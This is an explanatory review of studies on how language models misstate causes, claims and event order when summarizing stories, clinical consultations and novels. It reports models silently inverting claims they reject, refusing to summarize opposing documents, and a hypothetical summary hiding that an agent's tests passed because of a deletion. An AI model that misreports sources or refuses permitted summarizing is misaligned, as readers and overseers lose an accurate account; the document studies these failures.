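When the stories were built from web sentences and contradicted what the model believes, GPT-4o's standard answers were barely better than chance. This may be partly because the researchers built the stories by joining sentences from unrelated pages. One story is supposed to show that bankruptcy leads to bad credit, then rejection, then anger. It opens with a serial bully whose anger comes from rejection, and continues with what looks like an advertisement for loans. The bully's rejection has nothing to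 do with a loan application, so a reader could reasonably deny that the text links bankruptcy to anger.

The model-written stories are better evidence because their sentences follow from one another. Even in these stories, a conflict with what the model believes reduced GPT-4o's standard accuracy by more than 30 points.

The same habit could lead a model to replace the stated cause with the usual one in a summary. For example, a model summarizing the agent's log might write that the tests passed because of the library update, even though the reason recorded in the log is the deletion.

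### Why writing out the chain helped

The graph method shows that the models could usually find a story's causal links but had more trouble using them to answer questions. GPT-4o often wrote out the causal chain of a reverse story correctly, then contradicted it when answering a question about two of the events.

Yamin and colleagues suggest that writing out the whole chain of events makes a model work through the entire story, whereas a question about two events lets it use a shortcut. But when they gave GPT-4o its own chain together with the story, the improvement on stories told in reverse disappeared. This is surprising because the prompt explained that each event in the chain was a cause of every later one, so the model only had to look up the answer. The researchers conjecture that seeing the story again led the model to use the shortcut again, but they didn't test this separately.

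Some of the graph method's success probably comes from its format. In the CauseNet experiments, the prompt listed all the events and asked for a single chain that included every one, so the model couldn't reject an unlikely link. A program then read the answer from the chain, so the model had no later chance to change it.

The method helped less with branching stories, in which one event has several effects or several events have the same effect. For example, heavy rain might cause both a power cut and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. On branching stories built from CauseNet, the models were somewhat less accurate than on simple chains, and writing out the links made no significant difference. Most real documents branch, and they don't come with a list of events.

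Summarizing resembles the graph method in that the model has to deal with the whole text, so models might swap causes less often in summaries than in these yes-or-no answers. But a summary can leave links out, while the graph prompt made the model place every event. A model could list a document's causal links before it writes the summary, and a person or a separate program could then compare the two. Giving the list back to the model with the document might not help, judging by GPT-4o's results.

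### Models that reason at length

For the revised paper, Yamin and colleagues added GPT-5 Thinking to the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 models. GPT-5 Thinking is trained to reason at length before answering, and they ran it at high reasoning effort. It closed the gap between forward and reverse tellings, but made a few mistakes on forward tellings, which several older models had answered perfectly. The researchers take those mistakes as a sign that GPT-5 was reasoning and not just following the order of the story.

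Extra reasoning also seems to help when a story conflicts with a model's prior knowledge, but model size alone didn't. In the invented stories, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on conflicts than the Llama models, possibly because those two had learned more from their training data and so had stronger expectations to overcome.

Tests of chronology show a similar improvement. In 2023, Qiu and colleagues asked models whether one event in a text came before another, then asked the same question with "after". Even with worked examples, GPT-4 gave the same answer to both questions in 27% of cases. Most of the other models were much less consistent.

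Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested whether models could put historical events in order from memory. They first made sure that GPT-4.1 knew the year of each event. The model then ordered every list of two events correctly, but only 45% of lists of five, 10% of lists of ten and no lists of 20.

These figures make GPT-4.1 sound worse than it was, because one misplaced event makes the whole list wrong. The researchers also reported Kendall's tau, which compares the events two at a time and is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a completely reversed one. For lists of 20 events, it averaged 0.87:

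share of pairs in the right order = (1 + 0.87) ÷ 2 ≈ 94%

A list of 20 events contains 190 pairs, so on average about 12 pairs were in the wrong order. A long summary could likewise have most events in the right order and still misplace an important one.

GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking ordered every list of US presidents correctly, including one of 43 names. This suggests that the older results on ordering are a poor guide to newer models. It doesn't show that these models would summarize faithfully, since they worked from memory and had no source to misreport.

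### Summaries of claims the model rejects

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how models' prior beliefs affect their summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document. The documents in each pair were identical except for one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large scientific study. The confirming version made a claim the models would normally agree with, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, while the opposing version made one they would normally reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

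The researchers asked 22 models, including versions of the same model from different stages of training, to summarize each document in one sentence. Another model judged whether each summary faithfully reported the document's claim. A summary that also said the claim was wrong still counted as faithful if it kept that disclaimer separate from the claim. In a sample of 100 summaries, the majority of five human judges agreed with the judging model every time.

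The main measure, called FaithGap, is a subtraction:

FaithGap = share of faithful summaries of confirming documents − share of faithful summaries of opposing documents

Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized 99.0% of the confirming documents and 66.7% of the opposing ones faithfully. This gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest for any model given the ordinary request for a summary. The smallest, 3.8 points, was for an early version of the open model Tulu-3 8B that was trained without safety data. The documents in each pair differed only in the claim, so differences in length, style or difficulty can't explain the gaps.

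The most misleading kind of unfaithful summary was what Zahraei and colleagues call *silent inversion*, in which the summary states the opposite of the source's claim without signaling the change. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o's summary reported that a large international study had found "consistent evidence refuting" that claim. The claim is false, but the document reported no such evidence. Someone who read the summary to learn what the document said, perhaps to warn others about it, would wrongly conclude that the document was sound.

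### What the gap leaves out

FaithGap treats every departure from the source alike, so a model with a larger gap doesn't necessarily mislead more readers. On the 386 opposing documents with dangerous, unscientific or prejudiced claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time and silently inverted the claim 1.3% of the time. GPT-4o refused 1.3% of the time and silently inverted 14.5% of the claims. GPT-4o had the smaller overall gap, at 20.5 points, but its errors on these documents were much harder to notice, because a reader can see a refusal and go to the source.

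A model can also become less faithful without much change in the gap between its scores on confirming and opposing documents. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet to reason step by step before summarizing, it was faithful to only 10.3% of the opposing documents. Its score on the confirming documents also fell, to 42.4%, because it often treated them as fiction or satire. The gap stayed at about 32 points.

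The judging rules counted a summary as unfaithful if it used "claims" or added "according to the document" when the document stated that a study had confirmed something. Many editors would consider that wording more careful and no less accurate. Counting all such softened summaries as faithful would reduce GPT-4o's gap from 20.5 points to about 15, which is still large, and the remaining errors would be harder to defend.

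The documents were also unusually forceful, since each presented its claim as the settled result of a major study. A further test with 328 health posts from Reddit found only two silent inversions in 4,592 responses. With the ordinary prompt, the models were still unfaithful to more than a third of the posts, but mostly because they softened the claims. The rates of silent inversion in the main experiment therefore do not show how often it happens in everyday use.

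### Few of the claims are causal

Despite its name, silent inversion doesn't swap cause and effect. Suppose a source claims that immigration lowers wages. Each of these summaries is wrong in a different way:

- *Silent inversion:* "The study found that immigration does not lower wages."
- *Swapped cause and effect:* "The study found that low wages lead to immigration."

The first summary keeps the direction of the supposed link but denies that the link exists, which Ding and colleagues would call a contradiction. The second still links immigration to wages but swaps cause and effect. A checker that compared only the topics mentioned would miss both errors, and one that looked for an added "not" would catch only the first.

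Zahraei and colleagues don't say how many of their 940 claims are causal, but the number is probably small. They print 20 sample pairs, and only about four of the opposing claims state or imply a cause: that COVID-19 vaccines alter human DNA, that immigration reduces wages, that brain activity produces consciousness, and that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. The others include equations, stereotypes and claims about the shape of the Earth. Mathematics makes up 196 of the pairs, and claims such as the value of an integral don't involve causes.

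The gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 points show that a model's beliefs can override a source even when its only task is to summarize, which the question-answering experiments couldn't establish. But they don't measure how often summaries get causes wrong. Models very likely override causal claims too. GPT-4o denied one in its radiation summary, and it also reported "no evidence" of psychological harm to children of same-sex parents when the source had claimed such harm.

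The gap varied widely with the type of claim. Averaged across the models, it was 30.7 points for the dangerous, unscientific or prejudiced claims, 16.8 for ordinary facts and mathematics, and close to zero for disputed political, historical and scientific questions. The 16.8-point gap seems the most relevant to the causes in a typical report or story, because developers don't train models to avoid repeating claims such as "erosion raised prices", even though these may be surprising.

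### What training and instructions change

Much of the gap appears in later training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model that can already write. Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of the same models from different stages of this training. The largest increases came with direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. For Tulu-3 70B, the gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points. On the dangerous, unscientific or prejudiced claims, its silent inversions, in which it reported the opposite of what it read, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while softened summaries became only slightly more common.

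A likely reason is that training on the preferred responses rewarded harmlessness more strongly than faithfulness. When the researchers retrained a smaller Tulu-3 model on pairs in which the faithful summary was the preferred response, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which supports this explanation. They didn't test whether the retrained model had become less safe in other ways.

Safety training explains only part of the gap. When the researchers removed the safety examples from the training data in a controlled experiment, the gap after preference training fell from 40.4 points to 32.9 on dangerous, unscientific or prejudiced claims, but rose from 20.8 to 25.0 on facts and mathematics. So even without training to avoid harm, a model can be unfaithful because it relies on its own knowledge, much as GPT-4o was with the CauseNet stories.

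A request for caution had worked well against invented causes in research summaries, but an explicit instruction had mixed results with opposing documents. Zahraei and colleagues told the models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. The share of faithful summaries rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet, but fell from 86.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. Without the instruction, Gemma had often reported a prejudiced claim accurately and then added a separate note disagreeing with it. The instruction ruled out such notes, and Gemma became less likely to report the claim at all.

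A better instruction might ask the model to state the document's claim first and allow any objection in a separate sentence. For the radiation document, the summary could read, "The document claims that radiation is immediately fatal at any dose. This is false." Readers would then learn what the source claimed and why they shouldn't rely on it.

### Does paraphrasing preserve causal direction?

Few experiments have directly tested whether a model's paraphrase preserves which event caused which. The experiments on stories tested answers to questions, and FaithGap tested whether summaries affirmed or denied a claim. Other researchers have inserted order errors into finished summaries, but this tests whether a checker can detect such errors, not whether a model makes them when it writes.

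*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) had a model paraphrase each scientific sentence "while preserving its exact meaning, especially the causal relationship", then compared how well other models classified the causal relationships in the original and reworded sentences. The results were similar, which is weak evidence that the paraphrases preserved those relationships. But the study was designed to test whether the models had memorized the originals, not how often the paraphrases changed the direction of a causal link. Several of the models were also close to guessing, so they would probably have scored about the same even if some paraphrases had reversed cause and effect.

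To test this directly, researchers could ask a model to paraphrase the forward and reverse tellings of a story from the existing experiments, then ask people who haven't seen the original to infer the causal links from the paraphrase. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) already has suitable labels for grading each link (correct, reversed, unclear or missing). A reversed link would be an inversion and a missing one an omission. To find inventions, the researchers would also have to check each link in the paraphrase against the original story.

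The readers would need the option of leaving events unconnected. If they had to arrange every event in a single chain, as the graduate students did, they might use general knowledge to fill in a link that the paraphrase left out, which would hide the omission. Some readers should also work from the original stories, to show how many errors people make without paraphrasing. If readers recovered 98% of the links from the originals but only 90% from the paraphrases of reverse tellings, paraphrasing would account for about eight percentage points of the loss.

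## Clinical notes: causes the consultation did not state

After seeing a patient, a doctor writes a note of the symptoms, the likely diagnosis and the plan. Language models increasingly draft these notes from a transcript of the conversation. If a draft includes a cause that nobody mentioned, it can do harm, because the next doctor usually has the note but no record of the conversation.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check such notes sentence by sentence, and counted invented causes as one type of error. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product.

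### How the doctors checked the notes

The researchers used 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations from a public collection called PriMock. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each producing 25 notes, for a total of 450. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may have different error rates.

Fifty doctors took part and were paid £5 a note. Two of them compared each note with its transcript and labelled a sentence a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

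| Error | Sentences with the error | Sentences checked | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 | 12,999 in the notes | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omission | 1,712 | 49,590 in the transcripts | 3.45% | 286 (16.7%) |

"Omission" here means any missing detail that mattered, such as an allergy. The doctors didn't count missing causal or temporal links separately.

Asgari and colleagues divided the hallucinations into four categories:

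- *Fabrication* (82 sentences): the note contains information that the transcript doesn't support.
- *Negation* (56): the note denies a clinically relevant fact.
- *Contextual* (33): the note mixes up unrelated topics.
- *Causality* (20): the model "speculates the cause of a given condition without explicit support from the text".

The causality errors are invented causes, and no category covers inversions. In one published example, the patient's cough had begun before the breathlessness and had lasted more than three weeks, but the note stated that both had started two weeks earlier. The reviewers classed this as a minor contextual error, so the 20 causality errors don't include every mistake about the order of events.

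The paper's text doesn't give the number of major causality errors, and it describes negations as the most concerning type of error. But two of the three published examples of invented causes were major. In one, the note called a patient's chest pain "possibly stress related", although the doctor had never blamed stress. The error was major despite the word "possibly", because a reader who accepts stress as the likely explanation may be slower to investigate the heart.

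The third example, which the reviewers considered minor, was a sentence saying that smoking had worsened a patient's breathlessness. The same sentence appears among the published fabrications, where a reviewer called the assessment accurate but not stated in the consultation. The reviewers evidently did not separate the categories strictly, so the count of 20 is approximate.

### A tenth of the errors, not a tenth of the notes

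Causality errors made up about 10% of the hallucinations, which is a share of the errors and not of everything the model wrote. As a share of all the sentences, they were much rarer:

20 ÷ 12,999 ≈ 0.15%, or about one sentence in 650

A doctor reads whole notes, though, and these averaged 29 sentences. The 20 causality errors affected at most 20 of the 450 notes, or 4.4%. By the same calculation, all 191 hallucinations affected at most 42% of notes, even though they appeared in only 1.47% of sentences.

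These rates also combine results from good and bad methods. One unsuccessful experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and the total of 450 appears to include those notes. They had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes, so a doctor's own note isn't a perfect standard.

### The usual reason in place of the recorded one

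A model can also replace a reason that the record does give. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and family doctors each summarize 70 simulated patient records in about 100 words. Three clinicians rated each summary without being told who had written it. They identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'.

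A rater labelled only one of these a hallucination, and it was a false cause. GPT-4 wrote of a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and the repeat blood sugar test hadn't been done yet.

Worsening control is a common reason to raise a diabetes dose, so the sentence looks right to anyone who hasn't read the record. GPT-4o made a similar mistake with stories about unusual causes. A doctor who reads the sentence and believes the patient's diabetes is getting worse might add a second drug, when the patient was only moving up from a starting dose.

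One hallucination is too few to estimate a rate. The raters' suspicions about who wrote the summary may also have influenced the label, since the raters guessed correctly about 90% of the time whether a summary was by a person or GPT-4.

### Events in the wrong order

Errors in the order of events matter most in emergencies, where treatment depends on how long ago the symptoms began. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o's summaries of 31 recorded phone calls in which a doctor arranged to transfer a patient with a suspected heart attack to a hospital in Tennessee. Two resident physicians listened to each call and rated its summary.

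Two of the 31 summaries (6.5%) listed events in the wrong order. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. The researchers took these counts from the raters' optional comments, so some errors may have gone unreported. The raters' scores also agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

Seven summaries (23%) gave times that nobody had mentioned in the call. The prompt probably encouraged this, because it asked for the number of minutes since the chest pain started, even if the caller hadn't said. Wrenn and colleagues suggest asking only for times mentioned in the call, but they didn't test that prompt.

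GPT-4o also reported several times that a patient had received a drug when the doctor on the phone was only considering it or had it ready. A doctor at the receiving hospital might then withhold a drug that the patient still needs, or blame that drug for a symptom it couldn't have caused.

When a summary draws on several hospital visits, the model also has to work out which visit each fact belongs to. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, asked GPT-4o for one-sentence summaries of emergency patients' histories. With instructions alone, it presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit. Adding three summaries that physicians had written for similar patients greatly reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them, though the paper doesn't give error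 counts.

Emergency physicians compared 99 of the improved summaries with those written by the treating physicians and still rated GPT-4o's as more accurate, at 4.18 against 3.40 out of 5. But the method favored the model, because the raters checked both summaries against the written notes GPT-4o had used. The treating physicians had also talked to the patient, and anything they learned that way could look unsupported.

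### A cough before or after the drug

A constructed example shows how the order of two events can decide a treatment.

In this constructed consultation, a doctor sees a patient who started taking ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, on 3 March and developed a dry cough in the last week of the month. The doctor asks her to come back in two weeks if it hasn't gone. Neither of them suggests a cause. Two weeks later she is still coughing and sees a different doctor, who reads the note first.

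*Faithful note:* "Started ramipril 3 March. Dry cough since late March."

*Reversed note:* "Dry cough since early March. Started ramipril in late March."

A dry cough is a well-known side effect of ramipril. After reading the faithful note, the new doctor would probably replace ramipril with losartan, which also lowers blood pressure but is much less likely to cause a cough. The reversed note seems to rule out ramipril as the cause, since a drug can't cause a symptom that began before the patient took it. The doctor would probably continue the ramipril and look for another cause, such as asthma. The patient might leave with an inhaler to treat what is actually a side effect of ramipril, and keep coughing.

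The reversed note doesn't include a cause, so it wouldn't fit Asgari and colleagues' causality category. It would still count as a major error under their rule because it changes the treatment.

A more extreme inversion, such as "Started ramipril because of a dry cough", would do less harm. It would puzzle any doctor, because ramipril doesn't treat coughs. Leaving the order out, as in "Takes ramipril. Dry cough.", is also less dangerous than reversing it. A careful doctor would ask which came first, but may see no reason to ask when the note already gives an order.

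The note could also contain an invented cause, as in "Dry cough due to ramipril". This might well be true, but the patient could have caught a cold, and she would then give up a drug that suited her. Models seem prone to attributing symptoms to drugs. *irAE-GPT*, a study of how well GPT models find the side effects of immune therapies in medical records, reviewed 261 false alarms. In 186 of them (71.3%), the patient had the condition, but the record gave a cause other than the therapy, or no cause. The models were searching records, not summarizing them, but the same assumption in a summary would introduce an invented cause.

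### What changes to the prompt did

Asgari and colleagues changed the prompt or procedure between experiments and counted the errors in each set of 25 notes. One figure in the table, for minor hallucinations in Experiment 8, comes from an earlier version of their paper.

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 5 | 24 | 114 |
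| 8: new template and style rules | 1 | 7 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: list of facts first, then the note | 25 | 29 | 47 | 188 |
| 11: fixed fields and style rules | 2 | 1 | 0 | 54 |

Better prompts clearly reduced omissions. Experiment 11 used a format with fixed fields for health record software. Experiment 6, an earlier attempt at that format, had 61 major omissions. The evidence on hallucinations is weaker. Between Experiments 3 and 8, major hallucinations fell by 75%, but only from four to one, and the total fell only from nine to eight.

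The prompt in Experiment 3 told the model not to relate causes to medical conditions unless the physician had specified them. The prompt in Experiment 8 didn't include that instruction, yet its notes had fewer major hallucinations. The instruction's effect is unclear because the researchers also changed the template and several style rules, and they didn't report how many errors in each experiment were causal. Asking for caution greatly reduced causal claims in summaries of research, so a useful test would compare two prompts for clinical notes that differ only in the sentence about causes.

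In Experiment 5, the unsuccessful one, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, and major hallucinations rose from four to 25. In the experiments on stories, writing out the causal chain improved the answers, but a causal chain records how events are connected, and a list of separate facts may not. For example, "the patient takes ramipril" and "the patient has a cough" are both correct, but a model that has only those two facts must guess the order or leave it out. This could explain some of the new errors, though the researchers didn't test it.

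### What clinicians' review caught

The doctors who checked these notes had the transcript and were looking for errors. A busy doctor who signs a draft after a consultation may have only a memory of the conversation. Golchini and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly, and expect it to be worse under time pressure.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* provides the most direct test of whether physicians catch errors when they review drafts. Its audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one confabulation, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians had each used that draft to write a discharge note. Five removed the false procedures, and the least experienced left them in. A wrong cause would probably be harder to catch, because a doctor is more likely to remember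 whether a patient had a splint than whether anyone gave a reason for the pain.

Clinicians correct some causal claims. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts of 200 real notes with the versions that 73 clinicians approved. Of the 713 edited passages, 29 (4.1%) had changes in how certain the note sounded, such as "due to" becoming "likely due to", while 30.3% had changes to symptoms. The study sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and didn't compare them with the conversations, so its figures can't show how many false causes remained.

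Many reviews wouldn't reveal the problem even if doctors noticed it, because the forms have no separate category for it. In a trial described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. An invented cause would count as a hallucination, like any other invention, and a reversed sequence of events has no obvious category. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds timelines from mental health records, scores timing errors separately. But it groups unstated causes with unstated diagnoses and predictions, so its scores wouldn't give a rate for causes alone.

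Golchini and colleagues propose that each claim in a summary should come with the excerpt that supports it, so that a doctor can check it quickly. For a claim about cause or order, the excerpt would have to show the link as well as the events. If one excerpt mentioned the ramipril and another mentioned the cough, the reversed note would look well supported, so the doctor would also need to see the dates.

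## Book summaries that leave out the reasons

Unlike a transcript of a medical consultation, a novel was until recently too long for most language models to read in one go, so people had models summarize books in pieces. This can separate causes from their effects, because a novel may give the reason for an event hundreds of pages before the event. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 closely examined errors in summaries of books and stories. The models they tested are now outdated, but their methods still show which errors a reader can notice and which a reader is likely to miss.

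### Summarizing a book in pieces

*BOOOOKSCORE* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two usual procedures for summarizing books with language models. Both start by cutting the book into chunks, because the books in the study averaged 190,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the version of GPT-4 tested could handle only about 8,000 at a time.

In *hierarchical merging*, the model first summarizes each chunk separately. It then merges neighboring summaries and keeps merging the results until one summary covers the whole book. During merging, its input also includes some of the summaries it has already merged. But in the first step, it summarizes late chunks without any information from the earlier ones.

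In *incremental updating*, the model keeps one running summary. It summarizes the first chunk of the book, then reads each later chunk and adds whatever seems important, compressing the summary whenever it exceeds a length limit. The model always has some account of the story so far, but only what it kept in earlier compressions.

A constructed example shows how each procedure can lose a reason. Suppose a novel has three long chapters with these events among many others:

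*Chapter 1:* Ines, a doctor, moves to an island and rents a house from the mayor. She finds lead in the water from the school pump and promises herself that the children won't go on drinking it.

*Chapter 2:* Ines and the mayor quarrel over the rent.

*Chapter 3:* Ines keeps her promise. She breaks the pump with a hammer, and the islanders make her leave.

With hierarchical merging, the model may leave the lead out of its summary of chapter 1, where it looks like a small detail in a chapter about arriving on an island. Its summary of chapter 3 includes Ines breaking the pump but can't explain why, because her promise isn't in the text the model was given. Neither summary contains the reason when the model merges them.

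With incremental updating, the model may add the lead to its running summary after chapter 1. After chapter 2 the summary is too long, and the model cuts the lead to make room for the quarrel. When the model reaches chapter 3, where Ines keeps her promise, its summary no longer mentions the promise.

Either way, the book's summary might read:

"Ines, a doctor, rents a house on an island from the mayor. They quarrel over the rent. Ines breaks the school pump, and the islanders make her leave."

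The summary omits Ines's reason for breaking the pump. Many readers would guess that she did it to spite the mayor, and a model could make the same guess while merging or updating summaries. It might then write, "To get back at the mayor, Ines breaks the school pump." This sentence invents a reason, but it reads more smoothly than the version without one.

One possible fix is to bring back passages from the book when the summaries are merged. According to *SPD-RAG* (2026), which describes a system for combining information from many documents, Ou and Lapata showed that hierarchical merging can amplify hallucinations and proposed this remedy. Their paper, *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), also reports that if the passages replaced the summaries entirely, the result could become too specific and miss broader points. In the example, a search for "pump"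 would find the promise in chapter 1, but a reason that shares no words with the event it explains would be harder to find.

Both procedures are still used for texts that exceed a model's input limit. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) applies them to books, and *CourtPressGER* (2025) uses hierarchical merging to turn long German court rulings into press releases. People could review long records of AI agents' work in the same layered way.

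### What readers noticed without the book

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books with both procedures. GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen summaries of these books in training. Four annotators with proofreading experience read the summaries but not the books, marked every passage that confused them, and wrote a question about each one.

The researchers then sorted these passages into eight types of error. One was *causal omission*, which they defined as a reason or motivation that is "missing or under-explained". In one summary, a character named Proctor "seeks answers from Callista about the investigation", and the annotator asked why Callista would know anything about it. Chang and colleagues present causal omission as a new category, missing from an earlier scheme for labeling errors in story summaries.

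The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences for the four most common types under incremental updating.

| Type of error | Incremental updating | Hierarchical merging |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details about a person or thing | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Missing details about an event | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |

As with the clinical notes, errors that are rare per sentence are more common per summary. The annotators marked 840 errors under incremental updating and 353 under hierarchical merging. Causal omissions made up about 12.6% of the first total and 9.5% of the second:

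incremental updating: 0.126 × 840 ≈ 106 causal omissions in 100 summaries

hierarchical merging: 0.095 × 353 ≈ 34 causal omissions in 100 summaries

That is about one per book with a running summary, and one for every three books with merging.

Repeated updating and compression are a likely reason for the difference. Chang and colleagues also had Claude 2 write running summaries with chunks of two sizes. An average book needs about 93 rounds with chunks of 2,048 tokens, but only three with chunks of 88,000. GPT-4, as the judge, found no error in 78.6% of the sentences with the small chunks and 90.9% with the large ones. These scores cover all eight types of error, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better explanations.

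Hierarchical merging had fewer causal omissions, but this doesn't mean that its summaries preserved more of the books' reasons. They may have avoided some gaps by mentioning fewer events. If a summary leaves out both the lead and the broken pump, a reader has no gap to notice. For level of detail, the annotators preferred the running summaries in 83% of comparisons and the merged ones in 11%.

The method also can't detect a false reason that makes sense. An annotator who reads only that Ines breaks the pump will probably ask why, but has no reason to ask if the summary wrongly says she did it to get back at the mayor. Chang and colleagues measured coherence, or how well a summary holds together by itself, and left faithfulness to later work.

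Some of the gaps may be faithful to the book, since a novel can deliberately leave a character's motive unexplained. Annotators without the book couldn't tell these cases from real omissions. When other annotators reviewed the marked passages, they agreed that 79.7% were confusing, but the researchers had no measure of how many gaps all the annotators had missed.

### What readers noticed when they knew the book

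To find false reasons, someone has to compare the summary with the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) kept the cost down by hiring 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 recent books by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. GPT-4 was instructed to keep the time, place and cause with each claim where possible, so a claim could still include a reason.

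The readers judged each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book. They rated 90.9% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, compared with 68.7% of those from Mixtral, an open model.

Kim and colleagues then analyzed 205 unfaithful claims by subject. Claims about causes and effects made up 11.2%, far fewer than claims about events (31.5%) or about the state of a character or relationship (38.6%). In one summary, a woman's abusive ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect "due to the meticulous nature of the murders", when in the book the reason is that he had abused her. Checking only the events would miss this error, because he does become a suspect.

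Motives had no category of their own. Some would count as causes, while others could fall under "introspection", which covered characters' thoughts and feelings and made up 7.5%. The example for that category also contains a causal claim, that meeting another writer led a character to admire her. The reader objected that the character never admires her. The 11.2% figure therefore probably underestimates the share of unfaithful claims that gave a wrong reason.

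The analysis also left out the claims that readers marked as partly supported, which ranged from 6.7% of the total for Claude 3 Opus to 17.2% for Mixtral. That group could easily include claims with the right event and the wrong reason, such as "To get back at the mayor, Ines breaks the school pump" when she breaks it for a different reason.

About half of the unfaithful claims (50.2%) could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, while the book directly contradicted 36.8%. These figures cover every kind of unfaithful claim, but false claims about motive seem especially likely to require indirect reasoning. The novel about Ines might never state that she wasn't taking revenge, so a reader would have to connect her promise in chapter 1 with what she does in chapter 3.

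This was difficult for software too. In a test on seven of the books, the best automatic checker, Claude 3 Opus given the whole book, scored only 0.58 at identifying unfaithful claims, where 1 is perfect. *LongNovel* (2026) tests automatic checkers on passages of up to about 100,000 tokens.

Readers also commented on each summary as a whole, and they complained about chronology in 33.3% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 61.5% of those by Mixtral, with the other three models in between. The instructions asked for comments on chronology. The readers also saw a list of claims instead of the original paragraphs, so splitting the text may have caused some of the complaints.

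Omissions were even more common, appearing in 52% to 85% of summaries, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues sorted them into missing characters, events, details, relationships and themes. A missing reason could fit several of these categories, so the results can't be compared with the earlier rates of causal omission.

### When several readers miss the same error

Most claims in *FABLES* were checked by only one reader. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) found in *STORYSUMM* that even several people can agree on a summary and still overlook its errors. Their 32 stories came from Reddit and were mostly under a page long, so the annotators could read them in full. GPT and Claude models wrote the 96 summaries.

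Three annotators checked every sentence and agreed closely (0.85 out of 1, after correcting for chance). A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. By this rule, 61 of the 96 summaries (63.5%) were faithful.

Three of the researchers then read each summary and discussed their disagreements until they reached a verdict. Separately, GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three new annotators decided whether each one was real. After the researchers removed false alarms from the GPT-4 method and combined all the results, only 36 summaries (37.5%) still counted as faithful.

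The original annotators had therefore found 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, a recall of 58%. Their close agreement didn't reveal the 25 they missed, because annotators also agree when they all miss the same error.

One of the errors the annotators missed was about a motive. A story's narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and announces that "her heart was mine". The summary says he dreams of finding love, but the ending reveals that he invited her over to kill her and eat her heart. The error is obvious once someone points it out, but the romantic reading is so familiar that the annotators accepted it.

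Another error concerned timing. In a summary of a rescue story, the radio comes to life as the team is about to leave, but nothing in the story indicates that they were leaving. Only the annotators with GPT-4's suggestions found this error. However, GPT-4 also flagged a correct statement that a character was the victim of a curse, and the annotators accepted the suggestion, so someone still has to check each suggested error against the story.

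Subbiah and colleagues didn't count causal errors separately. But if three people can miss this many errors in summaries of one-page stories, readers of whole novels probably miss some too, so *FABLES* may contain more unfaithful claims than its readers found.

### Models that read the whole text

A model that reads all three chapters about Ines at once can connect her promise with the broken pump, but it still has to choose what to leave out. Studies from 2025 and 2026 don't report how often summaries of whole books omit reasons, though they suggest several ways this could still happen.

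Summaries of even very short texts can leave out the reasons for events. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) asked models to summarize 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so its summary doesn't explain how the sleeping dragon came to chase the prince.

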